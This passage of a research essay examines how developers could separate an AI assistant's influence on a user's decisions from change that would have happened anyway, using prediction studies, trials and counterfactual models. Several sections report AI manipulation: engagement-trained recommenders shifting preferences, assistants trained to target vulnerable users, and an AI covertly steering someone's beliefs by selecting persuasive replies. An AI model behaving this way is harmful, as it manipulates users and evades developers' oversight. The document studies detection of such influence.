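"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, though. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects that an outcome's predictability always depends on the information available, so nobody can call it unpredictable in general. Lundberg and colleagues' definition allows for this, since predicting the outcome from different variables would be a different task.

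The objection matters because a developer who judges Mara's year in December has information that nobody had in January. If her ward closed in May, the developer can include that in the simulation, and the closure is no longer a source of error. This works only for events that would have happened without the assistant. The ward would have closed anyway, but a quarrel with her manager in June might have started with something the assistant suggested.

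### Whole populations and language models

Some researchers have had better results with government records. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained the model life2vec on Danish registers. The model represents each life as a text in which each job, salary payment or hospital visit is a sentence. It used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years, and scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11% better than the older methods.

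The paper presents this as evidence that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible", in contrast to the Fragile Families results. The contrast may be smaller than it looks. The survival score is a kind of correlation, and squaring it gives about 0.17, close to the best R² in the contest, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. Chance events also limited the model. The 2023 preprint looked at five people who died although the model had predicted they would live. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

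In a task closer to predicting a verdict, the preprint's model also predicted how people had answered four personality questions, including whether they felt "reasonably satisfied" with themselves overall. It did better than a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

The most informative test for Mara is probably a contest to predict births. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used surveys with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about six million. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual births a model predicted with the share of its predicted births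 that happened. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| The person's stated intentions | 0.64 | – |
| Language model trained on life histories | – | 0.57 |
| life2vec, adapted to this task | – | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated upper limit | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The survey sample had a higher birth rate, which makes a high F1 easier to get. With an adjustment for this, the best survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, still at least as high as the best register model.

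Sivak and colleagues estimated the upper limit on prediction by simulating couples whose intentions never changed, leaving only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception to chance. The real limit is probably lower, because people also lose jobs, split up and change their minds. Most of the gap between the best models and this limit remains unexplained. Training on more people wouldn't close the gap, because predictions barely improved beyond about 1,000 people in the survey and 100,000 in the registers. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

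Asking people what they intended to do helped most. That single question predicted better than the best model that used decades of records on millions of people, although the difference in birth rates exaggerates its lead. When the researchers removed intentions from two of the survey models, no other variables could make up for the loss. So a developer who can ask Mara only one question in January should probably ask whether she plans to leave nursing. That would be a good start, although her answer would predict what she does more accurately than what she thinks of it afterwards.

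Language models have done better at predicting the next event in a life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 65,000 German life histories, which record 20 kinds of event such as marriage, starting a job and retirement. It correctly predicted the kind of event that came next 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method and 52.9% for a simple regression. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as any other method. But many of these events follow a set schedule. For example, someone who starts military service nearly always finishes it. The model had more trouble predicting changes in relationships.

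*LifeSentence* can also predict the rest of a person's life, 23 years on average, and many of the events it predicts really happened. But it generates a single future each time and gives no reliable estimate of how likely that future is. The paper says researchers must solve this before anyone uses the model for decisions about individuals. For Mara, it might correctly predict "job ends, age 38", but that wouldn't show whether she was glad.

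### Asking Mara to predict herself

Perhaps Mara could predict this better than any of these models. Before her first conversation with the assistant, the developer could ask her how she would feel in a year if she stayed in nursing and if she left. Psychologists call this kind of prediction *affective forecasting*.

People usually predict correctly whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant, as *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* notes in its review of earlier research, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In one experiment in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, participants made an offer that another person could accept or reject. Those whose offers were accepted had expected to rate their pleasure at 6.94 but rated it at 6.34. Those whose offers were rejected had expected to rate their displeasure at 6.01 but rated it at 5.52.

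*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) combines 48 studies of how well people predict their happiness. The average error was about 0.7 standard deviations, ignoring the direction of each study's error so that overestimates and underestimates couldn't cancel out. If the error is an overestimate and everyone's answers follow a bell curve, about three quarters of forecasters expect a stronger reaction than the average person has. The error was about the same for ordinary and life-changing events, though only four of the studies covered life-changing ones.

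This bias may be partly an artifact of how the studies measured feelings. Mathony and Messerli report an objection by Levine and colleagues, who originally collected the studies, that people predict their feelings about an event fairly well and that much of the apparent error comes from questionnaires that later ask about feelings in general. Some forecasts also show no overall bias. In *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, people predicted how they would feel while studying. Two thirds of their forecasts of positive feelings were within half a point, and the correlation between expected and actual positive feelings was 0.72. These forecasts were far more accurate than the digital twins' predictions. But studying is a familiar activity, and Mara has never run a shop, so she may predict her feelings about running one less accurately.

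She might also misjudge how much she will change. The *end-of-history illusion* is the tendency to believe that we have changed a lot in the past but won't change much from now on. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years but expected no change in the next ten. According to the paper, their answers fit how those traits actually develop with age, so this isn't clearly an illusion.

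Other evidence suggests that people do underestimate change, at least in personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than nearly every other characteristic they were asked about. Long-term surveys of 166,971 people showed that personality changes about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. The participants were rating people in general, so this doesn't prove that they would be wrong about themselves. Life satisfaction itself isn't very steady. In *Change and stability* (Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues, 2020), only about 20% of young Norwegian adults kept a stable level over 20 years.

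Mara's forecast is therefore useful, especially about her plans. It is weaker evidence about how she would feel in a life she hasn't tried, and it can't account for the ward closing in May.

### An average that no Mara would give

If nobody can predict Mara's verdict with much confidence, a good simulator will produce a range of verdicts, and the developer has to turn that range into a reward. The obvious way is to average the verdicts, as natural-shifts reward does.

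Suppose the developer runs 100 rollouts of Mara's year without the assistant under test. At the end of each, the simulated Mara scores two plans from −10 to +10. One is to quit and open the shop, which the assistant actually encouraged. The other is to take unpaid leave and try a market stall first.

| Plan | Verdicts in 100 rollouts | Average | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit and open the shop | 60 give +8, 40 give −7 | +2.0 | 60% |
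| Take leave and try a stall | 100 give +1.5 | +1.5 | 100% |

The shop's average score of +2 favors it, but no simulated Mara gives it a score close to that. In 60 rollouts she was tired of nursing for good and is delighted, while in the other 40 she moved to a ward she likes and thinks quitting was a terrible mistake. The average could also be +2 if all 100 mildly approved. Using the most common verdict would be worse, because the shop would score +8 and the 40 unhappy Maras would not affect the score.

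The ranking is also fragile. If the true share of delighted Maras is 56% instead of 60%, the shop's average falls to +1.4 and the stall ranks higher. None of the methods above can estimate one person's chances to within four percentage points. Even with a perfect simulator, a fresh set of 100 rollouts would put the stall ahead about a quarter of the time by chance. More rollouts would reduce this sampling error but wouldn't correct a biased simulator. Digital twins are known to vary less than real people, so a simulator might show only one of the two groups. If it is also too agreeable, another known bias, it will probably show the delighted group.

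If the assistant advises thousands of people, maximizing the average score also maximizes the total, and a developer may reasonably accept some bad outcomes in return for many good ones. But this assumes that one person's +8 can make up for another's −7, and a developer who looks only at the average won't notice that they are making this tradeoff.

A developer could instead reward a plan only if, say, 90% of the simulated Maras approve of it. The assistant would then favor the stall. But this rule would also discourage it from supporting almost any bold decision, including ones most people would be glad they had made. A simulator with less information about Mara would make the assistant even more cautious.

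A 60/40 split can mean two things. Mara's year may really have been that unpredictable, or she may have applied for a transfer in December and the simulator didn't have that information. In the second case, adding that one fact could change 60% to 5%, but the rollouts look the same either way.

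## How can change caused by the AI be told apart from change that would have happened anyway?

Suppose the developer asks Mara in January and again in December to rate how much she wants to leave nursing, from 0 to 100. She answers 40, then 56. The developer can easily measure this 16-point change, but needs to know how much of it the assistant caused.

### Two versions of December

Statisticians use *potential outcomes* for questions like this. A person's potential outcomes are the results they would have under each alternative. Mara has two: her December answer after a year with the assistant under test, and her December answer after a year under the no-influence baseline, which here is the plain assistant. Call these Y(1) and Y(0). Her January answer was 40, so:

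- Natural drift is Y(0) − 40.
- Induced change is Y(1) − Y(0).
- Total change is Y(1) − 40, the sum of the other two.

The developer knows that Y(1) is 56. If Y(0) is 54, Mara would have drifted 14 points anyway and the assistant added 2. If Y(0) is 30, she would have grown fonder of nursing without the assistant, so it caused 26 points of change, more than the total of 16. Even if the total were zero, the assistant could have had a large influence by keeping Mara where she was when she would otherwise have moved.

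Mara lives the year only once, so nobody sees both answers. Giving her the plain assistant the following year wouldn't help, because she would start that year influenced by the first assistant, and perhaps already running a shop. The missing answer has to come from a simulation or from other people.

### How far people move anyway

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, have found considerable change over the years in personality (Wright and colleagues) and life satisfaction (Lysberg and colleagues). For shorter periods, the control groups in recent trials give some idea of how much people change anyway.

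*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. After a month, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points among people who had the session and 7.26 points in the control group, so about three quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Changes in distress also varied widely within the control group. If they followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten people in that group improved more than the average chatbot user did.

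*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of a wellbeing app for students. Loneliness fell among students both with and without the app, perhaps because they made friends as the semester went on, but it fell faster among those with the app. Someone who looked only at the app's users would have credited the app with the whole improvement.

The timing of the first measurement can also produce drift. In Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, participants who started out very lonely tended to be less lonely four weeks later. The researchers note that this may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time, whatever happens in between. If Mara first wrote to the assistant after a terrible run of shifts, her 40 may have been high for her, and it might have been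 expected to fall even without the assistant.

### Simulating the missing person

The idea of simulating a person's natural drift and using it to judge an AI goes back to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A recommender shows each user a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may then change. The researchers wanted to predict, before anyone launched a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

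Preferences don't appear in a company's records, which contain only lists and choices. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to infer them:

1. The model reads the lists a user has seen and what they picked from each.
2. It estimates the user's current preferences, as a range of possibilities with probabilities.
3. A fixed rule converts this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice.
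4. Training adjusts the model to make the real choice more probable.

To predict a new recommender's effect, they repeatedly had it produce a list and used the model to simulate the user's choice.

They also needed a baseline, ideally the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and decide freely how to change. Since no such person exists, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They then scored the items a user chose under the new recommender by the preferences that user would have had with random recommendations. This is essentially the natural-shifts reward from the later paper.

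The researchers tested the method in simulation, because checking it requires knowing people's true preferences. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and they tended to shift toward whatever the user expected the feed to offer. Users' choices were more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each under a mixture of recommenders. They used 7,500 to train the model and 2,500 to check it, and averaged the main results over 1,000 trajectories.

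A recommender trained only for long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone into one region. With random recommendations, users stayed more spread out and drifted toward the other region. The reward for a second long-term recommender gave equal weight to engagement measured by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. This recommender scored lower than the first by current preferences, 5.28 instead of 7.49, but much higher by natural preferences.

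The table below compares the true scores, measured by natural preferences, with the learned model's estimates. "Original users" means the simulated people whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Long-term recommender | True score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on original users | −1.09 | +2.05 |
| All three scores, trained on original users | +4.57 | +3.88 |
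| Engagement only, trained on the learned model | −1.83 | +1.48 |
| All three scores, trained on the learned model | +4.43 | +4.41 |

In both pairs, the learned model correctly ranked the recommender with the broader reward above the one trained only for engagement, so a developer choosing between the two would have chosen correctly. But the model's estimates for both engagement-only recommenders were positive when the true scores were negative. A developer who used the model to check whether an uninfluenced user would approve of either one would have gotten the wrong answer after only ten steps.

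The estimates were also least accurate for the recommenders that manipulated people most. Carroll and colleagues warn that predictions can be less accurate when a new recommender puts users in situations that were rare in the old data, as a manipulative one is likely to do. In the first pair, the true gap was 5.66 points, but the learned model estimated it at 1.83. If a developer weighed the estimated gap against lost engagement, manipulation would look about a third as bad as it was.

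The users in a company's records have also already been exposed to its earlier recommenders. The paper's appendix proposes estimating a user's initial preferences from their later behavior, then simulating how those preferences would change with a different recommender. For Mara, this would mean using her messages from the whole year to work out what she wanted in January. But the method recovers only a person's initial preferences, not everything else about them that affects how they change. The training data also contains no true counterfactuals, so the method has to learn from how well it reconstructs what users actually did.

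Apart from some randomness, only the feed changed the simulated users, who had no outside influences such as a ward closure, a sister or a bad shift. The researchers acknowledge that real people's preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and that their method might need much more data to capture this. They had also designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work when the developers know the rule by which people choose, but not how well the method would separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway in a real person's life.

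### Comparing people instead

A randomized trial uses other people's answers in place of Mara's missing one. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups should drift by about the same amount on average. If the groups end up differing by more than luck would explain, the difference is an effect of what they did differently.

This works only for comparisons between the groups in the trial. Fang and colleagues compared nine groups, who used ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The trial could show that personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did. Across all the groups, people became a little less lonely and spent less time with others, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible, because every group had used it. The season or the holidays might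 explain both changes. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat longer.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, faced a similar difficulty in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After a month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. The personal conversations could have done harm, or the political ones could have done good. The researchers compared both groups with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, at the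 start of the month. The personal group had done about as well as those people, and the political group had done better. This suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

The trial also showed why the length of the interaction matters. On a 100-point scale, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having AI companions in future. Among people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

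Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) gave people relationship advice from a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that knew their answers to a survey, or one that knew nothing about them. Perceptions of the chatbot's usefulness and closeness changed over the five-day study, and the researchers attribute this mainly to repeated use rather than personalization. Since every group used a chatbot, they have to assume that these perceptions wouldn't have changed anyway. That's reasonable for opinions about a new chatbot over five days, but much less so for Mara's opinion of nursing over a year.

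Some trials do include a group without AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day, and found no significant overall effect on social health. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned people to a flattering AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. This is close to the trial Mara's developer would want, since the neutral AI resembles the plain assistant and career decisions were among the topics. After three weeks, people with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

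Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse by paying regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocking the assistants' websites in their browsers. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, yet those who gave it up for 14 days became less lonely and saw more people.

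| Trial | People | Length | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Three ways of using ChatGPT × three kinds of topic | Slightly lonelier after personal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Five degrees of warmth, two topics, with or without memory | Warm versions: 6 points sadder at parting, out of 100 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant overall effect |
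| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no AI | Flattering versus neutral: social satisfaction down 0.20 SD |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Two kinds of personalization or none | Most changes came with repeated use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | Loneliness down 0.10 SD |

A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how much people differ. In a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. Most of the effects in these trials are small by this measure, and none of the trials lasted much longer than a month.

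### Four hundred people for two points

Suppose natural drift over Mara's year has an average of 0 and an SD of 10 points, and the assistant adds an average of 2 points to people's wish to leave nursing. That is 0.2 SD, about the size of the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is 392, so the developer needs about 400 people with each assistant. A trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's, with about 90 people in each group, would detect an effect this small only about a quarter of the time, so their result doesn't rule one out.

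Researchers who test several outcomes need stricter significance thresholds. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD. Zhao and colleagues also planned for an effect of 0.3 SD, but the effect they found on loneliness was a third of that size, so their estimate is less certain than the headline suggests.

A longer trial could make the assistant's effect easier or harder to detect. If drift is random from week to week, its SD doubles when the trial lasts four times as long. Each group then needs about 1,570 people if the assistant's effect stays at 2 points. But if the assistant keeps influencing people in the same direction and its effect grows to 8 points, 98 per group are enough. The evidence on whether effects grow is mixed. The appeal of the warm chatbots faded in Kirk and colleagues' trial, while the difference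 in how much people socialized grew over the two weeks of Zhao and colleagues' study.

The developer would learn little about Mara even from a perfect trial of 800 people. With drift alone, about one person in 18 would go up by 16 points or more. If the assistant also added exactly 2 points for everyone, about one in 12 would go up that much. Mara's 16-point rise is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant affected her.

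The assistant probably affects some people more than others. Suppose its effects average 2 points, with an SD of 5, and are unrelated to people's drift. Since variances add, differences in the effect account for a fifth of the variation in people's total change (25 out of 125), and drift accounts for the rest. Mara moved 14 points more than average. The best estimate attributes a fifth of that, 2.8 points, to the assistant on top of its usual 2, for a total of 4.8, with a plausible range of about −4 to 14. No trial can confirm that the effects are unrelated to drift, because nobody can observe both in the same person.

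For some treatments, doctors get around this by giving a patient the drug in some weeks and not in others. That works if the effect wears off quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people could use AI again. And a month without the assistant would not undo a lease that Mara signed because of it.

### People who leave, and people who talk

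Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people may drop out before the end. The final results of Fang and colleagues' study included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

Dropout matters most when it depends on what the AI did. Suppose 400 people use the assistant under test, and it raises their wish to leave nursing by 2 points on average. The 40 people whose wish fell the most, by 16 points on average, quit the trial because they are tired of the assistant repeatedly mentioning shops. Among the remaining 360, the average rise is 4 points. If nobody similar leaves the other group, the effect appears to be twice its true size.

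In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of people in the 14-day group finished, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The researchers applied a statistical correction that gave more weight to finishers who resembled those who left, and the results were similar. That is reassuring, but the correction can use only what the researchers measured. If people left because of something that happened during the trial, those who stayed may differ from them in a way that affects the results.

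A trial also assumes that one person's assistant doesn't affect another person's answers, but nurses talk to each other. If Mara tells a colleague in the other group how happy shopkeepers are, the colleague's wish to leave may rise too, which would shrink the difference between the groups. If this reduces the measured effect from 2 points to 1.5, the trial needs about 700 people in each group instead of 400, and even then it underestimates the assistant's influence.

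Such *spillover* seems likely. Some of the people who gave up AI in Zhao and colleagues' trial asked relatives and coworkers for help instead, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that an AI's style can change how people feel about others in their lives. The developer could assign whole hospital wards to one assistant or the other, so that most conversations between nurses are between users of the same assistant. But nurses on the same ward have similar experiences over the year, so each adds less information. With 20 nurses per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between their changes, the trial needs nearly twice as many people as one that assigns nurses individually.

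### When the assistant reacts to the drift

In a long conversation, drift and influence can affect each other, so they are not always separate amounts that add up, as we have assumed so far. Suppose Mara has a bad month at work in March. With the plain assistant, this would raise her wish to leave by 6 points. The assistant under test responds to her complaints by talking about shops, and her wish goes up by 16. Without the bad month, neither assistant would change her wish to leave.

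The bad month would have happened anyway, so by the definition above, the assistant caused 10 of the 16 points. But it would not have caused them without the bad month. Someone could reasonably object that the assistant's conduct deserves the same score whether or not the hospital was short of staff in March. A developer can partly avoid this problem by training on many users, because the reward then depends on how the assistant treats people across all the months they might have.

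If one nurse in five has such a month, the average effect is 2 points, the same as in the earlier example. A trial that reports only the average can't distinguish an assistant that nudges everyone a little from one that pushes hard when people are vulnerable. Williams and colleagues showed that the second kind is possible by training assistants that mostly singled out the 2% of users who would reward harm.

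A trial can detect this if the developer knows which nurses had a bad month. Among those nurses, the effect is 10 points, and comparing 16 people in each group would usually be enough to find it. The developer would have to identify the bad months from something the assistant couldn't influence, such as staffing records, because Mara's own description of March might already reflect what the assistant told her about it.

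This feedback can also run for years, while the assistant changes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions for continuing the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mainly after the release of GPT-4o. Over the same period, people asked it more questions about their health and told it more about themselves. The newer models may have encouraged these changes, or people may have come to trust a familiar tool and given it more to respond to. Without a comparison group, the histories can't show how much each contributed.

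### Running out of people without AI

By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI study cited by Karnam and colleagues. More than a billion people now use AI, so trials increasingly have to recruit people who already use it. About half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year.

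If people in the control group use AI anyway, the measured effect gets smaller. Suppose the developer asks 400 nurses to go without an assistant, but half of them use a similar one at home. The difference between the groups falls from 2 points to 1, and detecting it takes about 1,570 people in each group. If all 400 used one, the assistant would appear to have no effect, however strong its influence was.

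Telling these changes apart is mainly a problem when the baseline is no AI. If the baseline is the plain assistant, a developer can still assign people to either that assistant or the new one, as long as participants don't use a third. But both groups have already used AI for years, so the trial measures what the new assistant adds to the effects of that earlier use.

Zhao and colleagues argue that studying people who start using AI will become harder as fewer non-users remain, and that experiments like theirs, which take AI away, will become more important. But these experiments don't quite show what Mara would be like if she had never had an assistant. After two weeks without one, she still has the beliefs she formed with its help, and she may have lost touch with the colleague she would once have asked. When they gave up ChatGPT, the people who had used it longest became less lonely than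 newer users did. This might be because AI had changed their lives more, or because they were different kinds of people to begin with.

### Influence that looks like a good discussion

All these methods treat influence as a departure from a person's predictable path. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, has described a case where this approach fails. An attacker tells an AI to talk with someone for as long as it takes to convert them to some religion, ideology or moral theory. The AI never threatens the person or says anything strange, and the messages look like an ordinary discussion of what is right.

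One defense would be a filter that predicts what a person would naturally come to think and flags any large departure as a sign of manipulation. But people also change their minds through honest reflection, sometimes in directions nobody expected, and the filter would flag those changes too if it failed to predict them. Dai worries that moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would conclude, and that people who distrusted each other's views could no longer work together to fix the filters.

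Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied that a defender should examine the effects of messages instead of trying to judge whether the speaker has been compromised. In his view, recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates several natural messages and sends the one that pushes hardest toward a conclusion, an equally capable defender can see which way it pushes. One such message could be chance, but a long series pushing the same way would be suspicious.

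A rough calculation supports him. Suppose ordinary replies change Mara's wish to leave by random amounts, with a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.1 points. In each of 300 conversations, the assistant thinks of four ordinary replies and sends the one that most favors leaving. The best of four is about 1 SD above average, so each conversation adds about 0.1 points, and together they add about 31. Random replies would typically have moved her less than 2 points in either direction. A defender who could measure each reply's effect exactly would have strong evidence of a lean after about ten conversations.

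The calculation assumes, however, that honest replies would average 0. If Mara has good reasons to leave, an honest adviser's replies would lean that way too. Christiano accepts that a defender who never sees the messages the attacker rejected may be unable to tell a surprising push from a reasonable one. He thinks this happens only when the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender wants to defer to a discussion that includes those people. These conditions may hold quite often for questions of value.

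The developer of Mara's assistant has an advantage over Christiano's defender because the developer controls the assistant. The developer can return to any point in the conversation, generate replies the assistant might have sent, and compare them with the plain assistant's. But if the plain assistant is overly cautious and doesn't mention that Mara's savings would cover two years of rent, an assistant that does mention it will look manipulative.

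## Is there a fact about what the person would have concluded once the two lives diverge?

There may be no fact about what the uninfluenced Mara would have concluded, although we have so far assumed that there is one and that the developer only has to find it out. Two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in Alan Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False*, give us reason to doubt that assumption. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads and Tweedledum is sure it was tails. One of them is right, even if they never learn which. In the second, someone runs off with the coin before the toss, and the two brothers argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to think that either must be right.

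With a computer program, we can find out what would have happened if one thing had been different. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) studied simulated agents whose random events all come from one stored number, the *random seed*. They could rewind a run to any step, change one thing and continue with the same seed. We have no seed for Mara's year, so we can't rerun it. There may be a fact about what she would have concluded that we can't discover, or there may be no such fact.

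### Three steps to a counterfactual

The standard method for calculating counterfactuals comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. Some of those causes are hidden background facts, such as Mara's luck with shifts.

Mara's wish to leave nursing rose from 40 to 56 over the year. Suppose the model is that her December answer equals her January answer, plus 2 points if she used the assistant under test, plus the effect of everything else. Pearl's three steps are then:

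1. Infer the hidden background facts from what happened. Everything else must have added 14 points.
2. Change the cause. Replace the assistant with the plain one, which removes 2 points.
3. Predict again with the same background facts. The answer is 40 + 14 = 54.

If drift averages zero, an ordinary forecast for a nurse who starts at 40 would be 40. The counterfactual is 54 because it keeps the drift that Mara had. But the calculation is only as accurate as the equation, which assumes that the assistant adds 2 points for everyone.

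### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

A small example shows why data may not settle which equations are right. Each person has a hidden fair coin, U, which stands for all the background facts. X is 1 if they used the AI and 0 if they didn't. Y is their verdict on whether to leave nursing. In the first model, Y follows the coin. In the second, using the AI reverses the verdict the coin would otherwise give.

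| Coin | First model, no AI | First model, AI | Second model, no AI | Second model, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Leave | Leave | Leave | Stay |
| Tails | Stay | Stay | Stay | Leave |

Each column has one "leave" and one "stay", so under both models, half of the people decide to leave, with or without the AI. A randomized trial of any size would find 50% leaving in both groups, whichever model is true.

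Suppose Mara used the AI and decided to leave. In the first model her coin must have been heads, so she would have decided to leave without the AI too. In the second it must have been tails, so she would have stayed. The AI changed nobody's verdict in the first model and everybody's in the second. If the second model describes a fraction q of people and the first describes the rest, the chance that the AI changed Mara's verdict is q, and the experiments are compatible with any q from 0 to 1.

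Each model has a definite answer, so this is still a case of not knowing what the answer is. The developer could make progress by finding out what the coin stands for. If it stood for something in the hospital's staffing records, a trial could compare people whose coins landed the same way. But the same problem would remain for any part of the background that stayed hidden.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) discusses assumptions that researchers use to choose between such models. The usual assumption for yes-or-no outcomes is *monotonicity*. Under it, if the AI doesn't lower the overall rate of leaving, it never makes someone stay who would otherwise have left, and if it doesn't raise that rate, it never makes someone leave who would otherwise have stayed. The overall rates are equal in the coin example, so researchers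 who assume monotonicity would choose the first model, in which the AI changes nobody's verdict.

For more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. A person's outcome can switch to a different one only if the change of cause raises that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the probability of what actually happened. In one of their examples, restated here with jobs, the chances are:

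| Outcome | With the AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain as a teacher | 25% | 0% |
| Open a shop | 25% | 25% |
| Stay on the ward | 30% | 25% |
| Move to another ward | 20% | 50% |

Mara used the AI and opened a shop. Under one mechanism that fits these numbers, she would have stayed on her ward without the AI. This is odd, because removing the AI makes staying less likely and doesn't change the chance of opening a shop. Stability rules out this mechanism but allows another, in which she would have moved to a different ward.

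Both assumptions are plausible for many medicines. But Oberst and Sontag say that no data can test them, and they seem risky for judging persuasion. Suppose an assistant talks some contented nurses into leaving and the same number of unhappy nurses into staying. The totals don't change, so under either assumption we would conclude that the assistant changed no one's decision.

Oberst and Sontag also give a model that satisfies stability, the *Gumbel-max* model. Each possible outcome gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To calculate a counterfactual, we keep the bonuses and change the probabilities. They used the model to examine a new treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis. According to the model, about 10% of the recorded patients died but would probably have lived under the new policy. The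 new policy was actually worse than the old one. It stopped treatment while patients' glucose was dangerously low, and the model had no data on glucose. Oberst and Sontag recommend using such counterfactuals to pick out cases for an expert to review, which is a more modest use than setting a reward.

### When Mara's record stops being about Mara

Over a long period, the record of what happened can also become irrelevant to the other life. In *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) proved that, in the Gumbel-max model, the real outcome at a step has no effect on the counterfactual prediction for that step if none of the outcomes open to the real person are open to the counterfactual person. Suppose Mara signs a lease in spring when she might have kept looking. We learn that the random bonus for signing was high compared with the one for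 looking, but nothing about the bonuses for moving to another ward or staying put, which were the other Mara's options.

The prediction for that step is then the same as it would be for anyone in the other Mara's situation. Kazemi and colleagues say such a result is no longer a counterfactual, because it isn't tailored to the individual.

A chain of three steps shows how this can happen to Mara:

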